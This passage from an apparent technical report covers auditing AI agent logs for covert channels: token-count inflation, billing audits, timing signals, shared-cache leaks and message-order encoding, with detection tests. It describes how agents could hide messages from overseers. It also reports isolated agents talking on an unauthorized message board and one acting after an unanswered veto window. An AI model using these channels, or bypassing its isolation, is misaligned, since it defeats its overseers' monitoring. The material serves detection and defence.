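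The chi-squared example also used separate tasks because lengths tend to persist within a conversation. Forty messages from one conversation contain less independent evidence, so the test would flag more than 1% of honest samples. A sender that also imitates this persistence defeats both tests, and its capacity falls only from 1 bit per message to 0.88.

An operator who pads outgoing messages, as Zhao and colleagues propose, should log their length before padding.

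### When the same text costs twice as many tokens

A message's visible length can stay normal while its token count doubles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write in unusually small tokens (*FragToken*, September 2026). Averaged over three benchmarks, the altered models used between 1.99 and 2.46 times as many tokens as the canonical tokenization of the same text. The ratio for the original models was 1.00. In one example, an altered model used 19 tokens to write "She is as beautiful as a rainbow", which has 8 tokens in the canonical tokenization.

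On 50 everyday requests, an altered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens as the original, although its answers had 10% fewer characters. Together, five existing checks for abnormal prompts and outputs flagged 18% of the altered model's exchanges and 22% of the original's. None of these checks compared the number of generated tokens with the canonical number, which is how many tokens the tokenizer produces from the same text.

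That comparison is cheap. Let $n$ be the recorded number of tokens that the model generated for a message and $y$ the stored text. The auditor encodes $y$, counts the resulting tokens and calculates

$$r=\frac{n}{|\text{enc}(y)|}.$$

If A generated canonical tokens, the two counts are equal and $r=1$. To compute $r$, the auditor needs the right tokenizer and the exact output, but doesn't have to run the model. Both counts must cover the same tokens, since an end marker that the server counts but the text omits adds one to the server's count. Splitting one word into two tokens instead of one raises $r$ to 1.001 in a 1,000-token message and to 1.05 in a 20-token message, so the alarm threshold should depend on message length.

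The ratio stays the same when a different split has the same number of tokens, such as H+AVING instead of HAV+ING. It can also fall below 1, because byte-pair encoding doesn't always produce the shortest split. If a tokenizer merges b and c first, it encodes "abcd" as a+bc+d, even if ab+cd would use only two tokens. A sender could therefore mix longer and shorter splits so that the total looks normal. A log of the token IDs would show all of these splits.

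Hidden reasoning makes the ratio much less useful. Suppose the text of the o4-mini answer encodes to exactly 326 tokens. Dividing all 2,950 output tokens by 326 gives about 9, although nothing is wrong. Subtracting the reported reasoning tokens brings the ratio back to 1, but the auditor then relies on the provider's split between reasoning and answer tokens. If the answer had taken 652 tokens and the record listed the extra 326 as reasoning, the ratio would still be 1. The reasoning count would be only 12% higher, and nobody could tell from a single call that this was unusual.

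### Checking the counts that providers bill

Most research on token counts considers whether the provider might cheat. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider could report a longer split than the one the model generated, such as Da+ma+s+cus instead of Dam+ascus, and charge for four tokens instead of two. They prove that a pricing scheme removes the incentive to misreport only if each token's price is proportional to its number of characters, which anyone with the text can count.

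If the price stays per token, an auditor with access to the model can test the reported counts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would need, on average, to write the text it returned. Let $E_i$ be the reported count for reply $i$ minus this estimate. The auditor starts with a score of $M_0=1$ and updates it after every reply:

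$$M_i=M_{i-1}(1+\lambda E_i).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small positive weight, chosen so that the score can't become negative when the provider is honest. The auditor flags the provider if the score exceeds 20. For an honest provider, $E_i$ averages zero, so the expected score stays at 1. A non-negative score with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever exceeding 20. With $\lambda=0.07$ and exactly one extra token per reply, the score grows by 7% each time and passes 20 at the 45th reply. In simulations with small open models, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 replies and never flagged an honest one.

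From the log, this test needs only the prompt, text and reported token count of each reply, so it also works on old records without token IDs. It also needs the model's probabilities, and whether the tokenizer alone could be enough is an open question. The ratio $r$ uses only the tokenizer and is a reasonable substitute where honest output is nearly always canonical.

Neither method works on reasoning that the auditor can't read. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should instead judge whether the hidden count is reasonable given the prompt and answer. In CoIn, a system by Sun and colleagues, the provider computes a numerical fingerprint of every reasoning token and commits to them all with a hash tree, which produces one short value that would change if any fingerprint did. The auditor checks a random sample against this value and uses small trained models to judge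 whether the sampled reasoning fits the answer. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were forged.

PALACE (Wang et al., 2025) predicts the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer. With an auditing model of 1.5 billion parameters, 88% of its predictions for general questions were within a third of the true token count, compared with 58 to 64% for maths, coding and medicine. Errors partly cancel out over many requests. In maths, the average error on a single problem was 36%, but the total for the whole set was off by 7%.

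*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could pass all three audits while inflating counts by an average of 1,469% under CoIn, 247% under PALACE and 51% under the sequential test. The researchers conclude that the evidence has to come from something the provider doesn't control. One option is a counter in trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor whose results outsiders can verify. The counter could sign the true number of tokens in a visible reply. For hidden reasoning, it would count whatever the provider fed it, so the evidence would also have to show that the model generated those tokens.

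Cryptographic proofs could supply such evidence, but proving every request would take a lot of computation. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and asks for proofs only on those. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and a proof exposes the cheating 1% of the time when a request is affected, about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of catching it. The prototype reduced throughput by about 1%. This method can reveal that a provider routinely overcharges, but not whether the token count for a particular past message was correct.

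*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a billing protocol that produces a signed receipt for every call, with separate counts for reasoning and output. The auditor matches receipts one to one with the calls that providers accepted, so a duplicate receipt can't replace a missing one. Across five models, throughput with signed receipts was 94.4 to 107.4% of the baseline, and the values above 100% suggest that much of the difference was noise. A signature proves only who reported a count, so TokenProv also needs trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that the count is correct. The provider can postpone the proof until someone requests an audit.

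An auditor looking for covert messages usually suspects the model and may have good reason to trust the provider's counts. Even then, totals can show that A used twice as many tokens as its text required, but not which words it split. Hidden counts can also carry a signal. Lampson's program could leak data through its bill, and an agent can likewise raise its bill by reasoning for longer. Anyone who can read the usage records could receive this signal, but it would not appear in a text log. An auditor who has the count for each call can test these counts the same way as visible lengths. A monthly total is not enough for this test, nor is an estimate like PALACE's, which is often wrong by a third.

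### Why a message ended

A message may be short because the model had little to write or because something cut it off. The o4-mini record includes a *stop reason*, a code for why generation ended. Its value is "stop", which indicates a normal ending. Generation can also end because the model reaches its output limit, produces a stop string set by the caller, or triggers a content filter. A text log, as defined here, contains neither the stop reason nor the output limit.

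Output limits usually count tokens. With a limit of 2,048, a model that writes canonically tokenized English can produce about 8,000 characters. If it uses 2.5 times as many tokens for the same text, its message breaks off after about 3,300 characters. An auditor who sees only the text might suspect that the model deliberately withheld the rest, or that somebody deleted it from the log.

Hidden reasoning can use up the token limit before the answer begins. If the o4-mini call had been limited to 2,700 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, the 2,624 reasoning tokens would have left 76 for the answer. With a limit of 2,600, the customer would have been billed for 2,600 tokens but received an empty message.

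Truncated messages also distort tests on length. Many have exactly the same token count, which can look like a deliberate pattern, and nobody knows how long they would have been. Leaving them out removes the longest messages from the sample. A better approach is to test the complete messages separately and compare the share of truncated messages with the share in the baseline.

Some calls use tokens without producing any message. TokenProv requires receipts for calls that fail after the provider has accepted them, and it records how each call ended because the customer's policy determines which endings are billable. An operator without such a protocol can still store each call's stop reason, output limit, any stop strings, and separate token counts for the reasoning and the answer. Failed calls need an entry too, or the bill will include tokens that the auditor can't account for.

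## What timestamps must record to expose timing channels

Token counts and stop reasons show how much a model generated and why it stopped, but not when it produced each token. In a *timing channel*, the pauses carry the information, so the text, token IDs and counts can look normal. An auditor can find such a channel only if the log's timestamps are fine-grained enough and recorded at a useful point on the message's path.

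### Three intervals and what changes them

*Time to first token* is the time from sending a request to the appearance of the first token. *Inter-token latency* is the interval between one token and the next. The *gap between messages* runs from the end of one message to the start of the same agent's next one. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, write the total time for a reply of $N$ tokens as

$$T=\text{TTFT}+\sum_{i=2}^{N}\text{ITL}_i,$$

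where TTFT is the time to first token and $\text{ITL}_i$ is the interval before token $i$. If the first token takes 0.8 seconds and 1,000 intervals of 50 milliseconds (ms) follow, the message takes 50.8 seconds.

All three vary in honest traffic. A request to a busy server waits in a queue, and the server then processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token, so a longer prompt delays that token. *Prefix caching* shortens the delay by reusing the cached model state from an earlier prompt when a new one begins with exactly the same tokens. According to Yan and Zhang, this often cuts latency by as much as 73%, so an agent that sends the same request twice may get a much faster answer the second time.

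The intervals between tokens depend on how many requests the server processes in one batch, because a larger batch usually takes longer per step. They also depend on *speculative decoding*, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead, checks them in one pass and keeps the ones that the model accepts. Tokens then come in bursts, which are larger for predictable text. The network may also delay data and deliver tokens together that the model generated 50 ms apart.

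The gap between messages includes tool calls, hidden reasoning and waiting for other agents. A text log has only one timestamp per message, so it can't separate this gap from the time spent writing. If two messages ended 60 seconds apart, the agent may have paused for 10 seconds and written for 50, or paused for 50 and written for 10.

### Two messages that both take 50 seconds

Suppose A's message has 1,001 tokens and therefore 1,000 intervals. In an honest run, every interval lasts 50 ms. In a covert run, 500 last 40 ms and 500 last 60 ms, in an order that depends on a secret. The totals are identical:

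$$500\times 40\text{ ms}+500\times 60\text{ ms}=50\text{ s}=1{,}000\times 50\text{ ms}.$$

The two runs have the same start time, end time and average interval, so no test can distinguish them in a log that records only start and end times. But the 500 short and 500 long intervals can be arranged in $\binom{1000}{500}\approx 2^{995}$ orders, enough to carry about 995 bits, or 124 bytes. An auditor can see the difference between the runs if the log records the time of every token.

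Rounding the timestamps can hide the covert channel again. If the log rounds each time down to a multiple of 20 ms, honest tokens at 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 ms get the timestamps 0, 40, 100, 140 and 200. The recorded intervals are then 40, 60, 40 and 60 ms, and the full message has 500 of each, just like the covert one. An auditor who only counts the intervals of each length would find no difference between the two messages. The order of the intervals would still reveal the covert message, because the honest intervals strictly alternate.

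With timestamps in whole seconds, the auditor can only count tokens per second. The honest run has 20 in each second, and the covert run usually has 19 to 21, though its counts match the honest run's exactly if its short and long intervals balance within every second. At a resolution of 5 ms or finer, the auditor can tell intervals of 40, 50 and 60 ms apart. Most computers can record microseconds, so there is little reason to round timestamps before storing them.

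### Where the clock sits

Three programs could timestamp a token: the *inference engine*, which runs the model; the *gateway*, which sends the output out; and the receiver's software, which collects it. Engine timestamps show when the model produced each token, gateway timestamps show when it left the provider's system, and receiver timestamps show when B's software could observe it.

These can differ a lot, sometimes on purpose. The defence that Yan and Zhang propose leaves the engine alone and makes the gateway delay some replies, so that other customers can't learn from how quickly the server answers. The gateway shifts every token by the same amount $d$. If the engine produces token $i$ at time $a_i$, the token leaves at

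$$e_i=a_i+d.$$

The intervals between tokens stay the same, but the first token comes later. An auditor with only gateway times might blame A for stalling. With the engine's times as well, the auditor can see that the delay began after the model had finished its part. Comparing the two would also expose a gateway altered to add a signal, because the intervals would be steady at the engine but uneven at the gateway.

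Many services also send tokens in groups, which erases the intervals inside each group. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) estimated an average of 6 tokens per network event for Claude 3 Haiku, 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With groups of 50 tokens, the covert message above has only about 20 visible intervals of roughly 2.5 seconds. If the short and long intervals between tokens come in random order, the visible intervals typically vary by about 70 ms, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Grouping therefore also protects against a receiver outside the gateway, but someone with access to the engine could still read the signal.

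The grouping of tokens may change again along the way. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's API put one to three tokens in a packet and sent the packets at steady intervals, while DeepSeek's own chatbot sent each token separately, in bursts. An auditor who assumed that each packet held one token would get the intervals between the API's tokens wrong. The log therefore needs to record the number of tokens in each send or receive event.

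Clocks on different machines add their own errors. If A's clock is 30 ms ahead of B's, the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one of A's timestamps from another, but not when the auditor subtracts A's sending time from B's receiving time. A message that took 20 ms to travel then seems to arrive 10 ms before A sent it. Such errors also make timestamps a poor guide to the order of messages.

A sudden clock correction distorts a timing test more than a constant error does. If a server moves its clock forward by 30 ms while A is writing, one 50 ms interval becomes 80 ms in the log. Operating systems provide a *monotonic clock*, which never jumps backwards and ignores such corrections. The engine can measure token times on that clock and record the ordinary time once per message, so that the auditor can align logs from several machines.

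### Who can see the pauses, and who can make them

B's model has no clock, so it learns about A's pauses only through its software or a tool. The software may pass on timing without anyone intending it. For instance, if A is slow, B's prompt may include a notice that A did not reply within 30 seconds, which turns one bit about A's timing into text. An auditor reading the notice in a text log can't tell how long A took, or whether the delay arose in A's model, the queue or the network.

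B's software can see A's pauses directly, as can anyone who watches the network or can read the timed log. A's model has little direct control over the timing of each token, because it only chooses tokens and can't make the server wait another 10 ms. With speculative decoding, it could influence the intervals through its wording, but the log would include that wording. A clean pattern of 40 and 60 ms intervals would therefore point first to the serving software, or to a person who had tampered with it. A model can more easily control the gaps between messages, by reasoning for longer or calling a slow tool before it answers.

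### How much a noisy channel can carry

Random delays blur a signal in the gaps between messages. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated how much information survives when messages pass through a queue with one server. The sender chooses when each message enters, and the receiver sees only when it leaves. Let $\mu$ be the number of messages the server can process per second on average, and suppose that processing times follow an exponential distribution, in which the time still remaining never depends on how long the server has already worked. If $\lambda$ messages per second pass through, the capacity is

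$$C(\lambda)=\lambda\ln\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\quad\text{nats per second},$$

where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

A simpler proof by Sundaresan and Verdú (2006), in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels*, shows where the formula comes from. At any moment the queue is either empty, so nothing can leave, or occupied, so messages leave at rate $\mu$. To let through $\lambda$ messages per second, the server must be busy for a fraction $\lambda/\mu$ of the time. With $\phi(x)=x\ln x$, the information per second is at most the average of $\phi$ over these two rates minus $\phi$ of the average rate:

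$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\,\phi(\mu)+\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)\phi(0)-\phi(\lambda)=\lambda\ln\frac{\mu}{\lambda},$$

since $\phi(0)=0$. Senders can approach this limit. The best rate is $\lambda=\mu/e$, at which each message carries one nat through its timing and the capacity is $\mu/e$ nats per second.

Suppose the server takes two seconds per message on average, so that $\mu=0.5$. The capacity is then 0.18 nats, or 0.27 bits, per second, which is about 955 bits an hour. That is enough to send seven 128-bit encryption keys every hour, in addition to anything in the text.

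A busy server can't be relied on to close the channel. Anantharam and Verdú proved that exponential processing times give the lowest capacity of any distribution with the same average. In *Robust decoding for timing channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú showed that some information gets through even when the server adds delays to jam the signal. These results assume long, carefully designed codes, and a simple sender would get less information through. They also assume a single server that, unlike a model server, doesn't work on many requests at once. For queues with several servers, Sundaresan and Verdú could give only upper and lower bounds.

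### Tests of regularity and entropy

The capacity limits how much A could have leaked in an hour, but doesn't show whether A leaked anything. To check that, the auditor compares the recorded intervals with intervals from traffic without a timing channel. *Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (Gianvecchio and Wang, 2007) compares four tests of this kind on network traffic.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the overall distribution of intervals. Let $S_1(x)$ be the share of intervals under investigation that are no longer than $x$, and $S_2(x)$ the same share in honest traffic. The score is the largest difference between them:

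$$D=\max_x|S_1(x)-S_2(x)|.$$

Suppose honest intervals average 50 ms with a standard deviation of 5 ms and follow a bell curve. About 2% are 40 ms or shorter, compared with 50% in the covert message, so $D$ is about 0.48. With 1,000 independent intervals, only 1% of honest messages would have a $D$ above 0.05, so the test easily catches this sender.

The *regularity test* checks whether the amount of variation stays the same over time. It divides the intervals into sets, calculates the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each set, and takes the standard deviation of the relative differences:

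$$R=\operatorname{stdev}\left(\frac{|\sigma_i-\sigma_j|}{\sigma_i}\right),\qquad i<j.$$

The timing of honest traffic tends to vary more at some times than at others. If three honest sets have standard deviations of 2, 8 and 4 ms, the relative differences are 3, 1 and 0.5, and $R$ is 1.3. A sender that uses the same code throughout might produce 10, 9.9 and 10 ms, which gives an $R$ of about 0.006. A low $R$ is therefore suspicious, although a server with a very steady load would also produce one.

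The third test, based on *entropy*, sorts the intervals into 65,536 narrow bins, chosen so that intervals from traffic with no timing channel fill them evenly. Small changes to many intervals make the counts uneven, even if no part of the distribution shifts much.

The fourth test examines order. Suppose honest intervals on a server with changing load are equally often short and long, but 80% fall into the same class as the one before, because busy periods last a while. The sender copies the honest mix of lengths and puts encrypted bits in the order. The three tests above may then find nothing. *Conditional entropy* measures how hard the next interval is to predict from the previous ones:

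$$\text{CE}(m)=H(X_1,\dots,X_m)-H(X_1,\dots,X_{m-1}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits and $m$ is the length of the pattern. Honest pairs are short–short or long–long 40% of the time each, and short–long or long–short 10% each. Their entropy is 1.72 bits. Subtracting 1 bit for a single interval leaves 0.72. In the covert message all four pairs are equally common, so the result is $2-1=1$ bit.

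For longer patterns this measure breaks down. Among 1,000 intervals, almost every pattern of length 20 occurs only once. Each one then seems to follow from its first 19 intervals, and even coin flips get a score near zero. The *corrected conditional entropy* compensates by adding a penalty:

$$\text{CCE}(m)=\text{CE}(m)+p_m H(X_1),$$

where $p_m$ is the share of patterns of length $m$ that occur only once. The final score is the lowest value over all $m$. For patterns of length 2 the penalty is zero in both messages. If the auditor uses that length and raises an alarm above 0.78 bits, about 1% of honest messages trigger it, while the covert message will almost certainly score above 0.99. A sender that also imitates the 80% persistence passes, and can still send up to 0.72 bits per interval.

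Gianvecchio and Wang used samples of 2,000 packets and five bins for the last test. They set every threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1% and tried three covert channels. One sent either a packet or nothing in each time slot of 40, 60 or 80 ms. Another replayed delays from real web traffic in an order that depended on the message. The third added up to 20 ms to the delays between keystrokes in a remote login session. Those delays averaged 1.26 seconds.

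| Channel | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Regularity | Entropy | Corrected conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet or silence in each slot | 100% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Real delays in a new order | 2% | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| Up to 20 ms added to real delays | 1% | 2% | 100% | 4% |

No single test caught all three channels, but the two entropy tests together did. The regularity test did badly because honest traffic varied so much. Scores for honest traffic averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 23, which forced the threshold down to 0.34, right at the first channel's typical score. Timestamp resolution also matters, because the third channel's changes of up to 20 ms would probably disappear in a log that rounds to a tenth of a second.

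The perfect detection rates are unlikely to hold for agents, because the honest samples were web traffic and remote logins from 2007 and the researchers generated the covert traffic themselves. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, a system with 10,000 honest messages a day produces about 100 false alarms a day, so a single alarm is a reason to check the engine times and server load before suspecting A.

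### What eavesdroppers learn from honest traffic

Recent research on timing in language models studies outside eavesdroppers who try to work out what honest users and models are writing. None of it tests whether models signal to each other, but it is relevant here because it measures how strongly timing depends on the text when models aren't signaling.

McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, tested whether someone recording encrypted traffic could tell if a conversation was about a particular topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and arrival time of each packet visible. Classifiers trained on this data scored above 97% for 17 of the models, compared with the 50% the researchers gave for random guessing. The score combines the share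 of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of the conversations it flags that are on the topic.

Most of that came from packet size. With timing alone, the best classifier for each model scored between 58% and 85%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent many tokens at once, timing scored 83% and size 79%. The researchers projected that, for 17 models, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of those conversations without false alarms. They warn that this extrapolates well beyond their test data.

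They also tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect. Adding random text to each packet, grouping five tokens together and injecting fake packets each lowered the score from about 98% to between 93 and 95%. Grouping worked much better for most other models. By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed piece, which hides the sizes of the pieces but does not change their timing. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

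Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a chat application and found full defences in only one. A provider may pad its packets, but a company that builds a chatbot on the provider's service often passes the tokens on without padding. The researchers then trained classifiers to identify which of ten medical or legal topics a conversation was about. One version used only the number of tokens in each group, which an eavesdropper can partly infer from bursts in the timing, and the other also used each token's length in characters.

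| Service | Groups only (medical / legal) | With lengths (medical / legal) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | 73% / 55% | 98% / 93% |
| GPT-4o programming interface | 11% / 10% | 73% / 81% |
| Qwen3-32B on vLLM, speculative decoding | 78% / 65% | 92% / 90% |

Token groups were useless for identifying the topic of GPT-4o conversations because 98% of its packets contained exactly two tokens. For the other two services, the groups alone identified the topic more than half the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because predictable passages come in larger groups. In the full attack, a language model wrote text that fitted the observed pattern and recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation, by the researchers' own measures.

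Agent systems leak in the same way. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted traffic between teams of two to five agents and the model they used. Using only timing and workflow features, a classifier identified the team's task from ten kinds 54% of the time when every agent could talk to every other, and 59% when a central planner coordinated them. Adding sizes raised these figures to 85% and 86%. All the agents used one small model on a local server, so traffic over the internet would probably be noisier.

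Timing differs between medical and legal questions, and between bargaining and coding, so an auditor's timing baseline has to match the task and the server settings. A baseline for message length also has to match the task. Because these timing differences can reveal what the messages are about, a log with timestamps is itself a privacy risk.

### Signals through a shared cache

Prefix caching leaks information between customers who never exchange messages. A customer can guess how someone else's prompt continues, send the guess and measure the time to first token. A fast response suggests the server had already processed the same text for somebody else. An attacker who repeats this can recover a private prompt piece by piece.

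Giving each customer a separate cache stops the attack but wastes computation. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this isolation raised the median time to first token for ordinary requests by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters. Their own system keeps the shared cache and counts how many new continuations of a sensitive text customers have tried. Once the count passes a limit, the gateway delays the whole reply to make the text appear uncached. This reduced the success rate of three published attacks to close to that of guessing, although attempts made before the limit still reveal a little.

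Two agents on one server could in principle deliberately signal to each other through the cache, though Yan and Zhang did not study this. One agent's requests change what is in the cache, which changes how quickly the server replies to the other. The agents exchange no messages, so a message log has no entry for the signal. An auditor would need each request's time to first token and the number of its prompt tokens that the server read from the cache. The engine has to record both, because a gateway that disguises cached replies from an attacker also disguises them in its own log.

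## Message order, gaps and concurrent agents

The order of messages can carry information even if the text, tokens and length of every message are ordinary. Unlike pauses between messages, the order usually reaches the receiving model, because the messages appear one after another in its prompt.

### How much an order can carry

Suppose A has ten messages for B and can send them in any order. There are $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. If sender and receiver have agreed on what each one means, A's choice carries up to

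$$\log_2(10!)\approx 21.8\text{ bits},$$

enough for any six-digit number. Most real messages are less free to move. If A sends five files and a comment on each, and every comment has to follow its file, each pair rules out half of the remaining orders. That leaves $10!/2^5=113{,}400$ orders, or 16.8 bits.

The same arithmetic applies to other lists. Four independent tool calls allow 24 orders (4.6 bits), and a request that goes to five agents in turn allows 120 (6.9 bits). A tool call with six named fields allows 720 (9.5 bits), because the order of fields in JSON has no meaning. Metere lists the order of fields, of images in a batch and of messages among the possible carriers. B's model can read the order of the messages in its own prompt. It can't read the order in which A contacted five recipients, because each of them gets only one copy, but somebody who watches all of A's traffic can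 see that order.

An agent can also signal by sending nothing, and Metere concedes that no filter can stop it from leaking one bit through the choice to send or not. If B expects a report from A every hour, A can leak up to one bit an hour. If honest agents skip 5% of their reports and A keeps to that rate, the limit falls to 0.29 bits an hour.

Agents sometimes openly treat silence as consent. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes an agent that announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. A text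 log records the announcement and the action, but it has no entry for the silence and doesn't show whether any other agent had read the announcement in time.

To test for such signals, an auditor needs to know each time A could have sent a message, which is another reason to log calls that produced none.

### How logs lose the order

Suppose A sends four of its ten messages in one second and six in the next, and the log rounds times to whole seconds. The auditor knows which four came first, but $4!\times 6!=17{,}280$ orders still fit the log. The order of ten messages can carry up to 21.8 bits, and the rounding loses 14.1 of them. If the database then sorts messages with equal times by their identifiers, the auditor sees a single order within each second that comes from the identifiers rather than from A.

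Many logs record messages in the order they arrive, which can differ from the order they were sent. A model can also write several tool calls in one reply. If the software runs them at the same time and logs each one when it finishes, the log shows the order in which they finished. The order in which the model wrote them is then kept only in the token IDs or the raw text of the reply.

Retries can make messages look deliberately reordered. If message 3 fails and the software sends it again after message 5, a log of successful deliveries lists the messages as 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. Software that removes duplicates deletes any signal in how often an agent repeated a message, and software that sorts the fields of a tool call before storing it deletes their original order.

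Sequence numbers solve several of these problems if A's software assigns them before sending. If the log contains messages 1, 2 and 4, then message 3 was lost. If it contains 1, 2 and 3 but an expected report is missing, A's software probably never sent the report. A missing last message leaves no gap, so the software should also record the final number when the run ends. A retry can keep the original message's number and add an attempt number. Numbers that the log assigns on arrival can't reveal lost messages, because those messages never get a number.

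B may also read messages in a different order from the one in which they were sent. On the board that OpenAI's agents used, each message was the name of an entry in a shared software cache, and the agents' usual tool for reading the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. Wijk and colleagues believe this is why the agents began their messages with "zz", which put them ahead of the other entries. Because a message's place in the list depended on its wording, an agent could read an answer before the question.

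As with token IDs, an auditor therefore needs both the sender's record and the receiver's. If A sent messages in the order 3, 1, 2 and B's model read them as 1, 2, 3, any signal in A's order did not reach B's model. If A sent 1, 2, 3 and B's model read 3, 1, 2, something between them changed the order, and the auditor should look there before suspecting A.

### Which message could have influenced which

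An auditor can answer part of this question without relying on the machines' clocks, which rarely agree. Leslie Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, starts from the idea that time itself derives from something more basic, the order in which events occur. He defined a relation called *happened-before*. The University of Utah's *Background*, a set of lecture slides, gives its three parts. Event $x$ happened before event $y$ if

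1. both took place at the same agent and $x$ came first, or
2. $x$ is the sending of a message and $y$ is the receipt of that message, or
3. a chain of such steps leads from $x$ to $y$.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. Rutgers University lecture notes describe this as a question of causality rather than chronology, because it depends on whether one event "could have seen the other".

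A *logical clock* is a counter that follows this relation. Each agent's counter starts at zero and goes up by one at every event. Each message carries the value of its sender's counter. On receipt, the receiver sets its own counter to the larger of the two values, then adds one.

Suppose A sends $m_1$ to B, and C sends $m_3$ to A, before either has received anything. Both sends are numbered 1. B receives $m_1$ (number 2) and sends $m_2$ to C (3). A receives $m_3$ (2) and sends $m_4$ to B (3). C receives $m_2$, takes the larger of its own last number, 1, and the message's number, 3, and adds one to get 4. It then sends $m_5$ to A (5).

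| Message | From and to | Sender had received | Logical clock | Vector clock (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | A to B | nothing | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $m_2$ | B to C | $m_1$ | 3 | 1, 2, 0 |
| $m_3$ | C to A | nothing | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $m_4$ | A to B | $m_3$ | 3 | 3, 0, 1 |
| $m_5$ | C to A | $m_2$ | 5 | 1, 2, 3 |

If one event happened before another, it has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that it happened before. Message $m_4$ has the number 3 and $m_5$ has 5, yet $m_4$ could not have influenced $m_5$, because no message that A or B sent after $m_4$ had reached C. An auditor who has only the logical clocks can rule out that $m_5$ influenced $m_4$, but not that $m_4$ influenced $m_5$.

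*Vector clocks* remove this ambiguity. *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system* (Anderson, 2007) lists them as a second kind of logical clock, beside Lamport's. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent and raises only its own counter at each event. When it receives a message, it first sets each counter to the larger of its current value and the value sent with the message, then raises its own. One event happened before another if and only if none of its counters is larger than the other's matching counter and at least one is smaller.

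The first counter of $m_4$ is 3, because sending it was A's third event. The first counter of $m_5$ is 1, because C had counted only the first of A's events when it sent $m_5$. The third counter is 1 for $m_4$ and 3 for $m_5$. Each message has the larger value in one of these counters, so the two are concurrent. Of the ten pairs among these five messages, six are ordered and four are concurrent.

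Vector clocks can't show which of two concurrent messages was sent first. Five messages can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those orders fit the vector clocks in the table. Somebody who watched the network would know which of the eight occurred, so the agents together could have used the order to send that person up to 3 bits that the clocks don't record. To recover those bits, the auditor needs timestamps or a central component that received every message.

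With 1,200 agents, a vector clock would add 1,200 counters to each message. It is simpler to record with each message which other messages had entered the sender's prompt since the sender's previous message. An auditor can later compute the vector clocks from these links. The links should be based on when a message enters the prompt rather than when it is delivered, because the recipient's software may hold a message for several minutes before the model reads it. Even then, the links show only that one message could have influenced another.

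### Testing for a signal in the order

The auditor first needs a set of messages that A was free to reorder. All must have been ready before A sent the first, and none may depend on another. The auditor labels the messages by their role in the task, such as the reports on files 1 to 5, and compares their order over many repetitions with their order in honest runs of the same software.

The number of repetitions needed depends mostly on how regular honest agents are. Suppose they report on five files in the order of the file list 80% of the time, independently from one task to the next. A sender that uses encrypted bits to choose among all 120 orders uses the usual one less than 1% of the time. With five repetitions, an alarm set to go off at four or more departures from the usual order flags an honest agent 0.7% of the time and flags this sender almost every time.

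A sender might use the usual order half the time and one other order the rest of the time. An alarm triggered by 15 or more departures from the usual order in 40 repetitions would catch this sender 96% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. These figures would hardly change with ten files instead of five.

Detection is much harder if the honest order is random, for instance because parallel calls finish unpredictably. A sender that uses all orders equally often then looks exactly like an honest one, however many repetitions the auditor sees. The auditor can catch only a sender whose code favours some orders or leaves some out.

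One way to find such a code is to count how often each order occurs, but the chi-squared test needs about five expected occurrences of every order. Counting pairs of repetitions with the same order takes less data. With $n$ messages, two honest repetitions match with probability $1/n!$. If the sender uses only half of the orders, that probability doubles. $N$ repetitions form about $N^2/2$ pairs, and the two cases become easy to tell apart once the auditor expects about 22 matches from an honest agent and 44 from the sender. This gives

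$$N\approx\sqrt{2\times 22\times n!}\approx 6.6\sqrt{n!}.$$

At that point the test catches the sender about 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

| Messages | Possible orders | Repetitions for five per order | Repetitions when counting matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 120 | about 30 |
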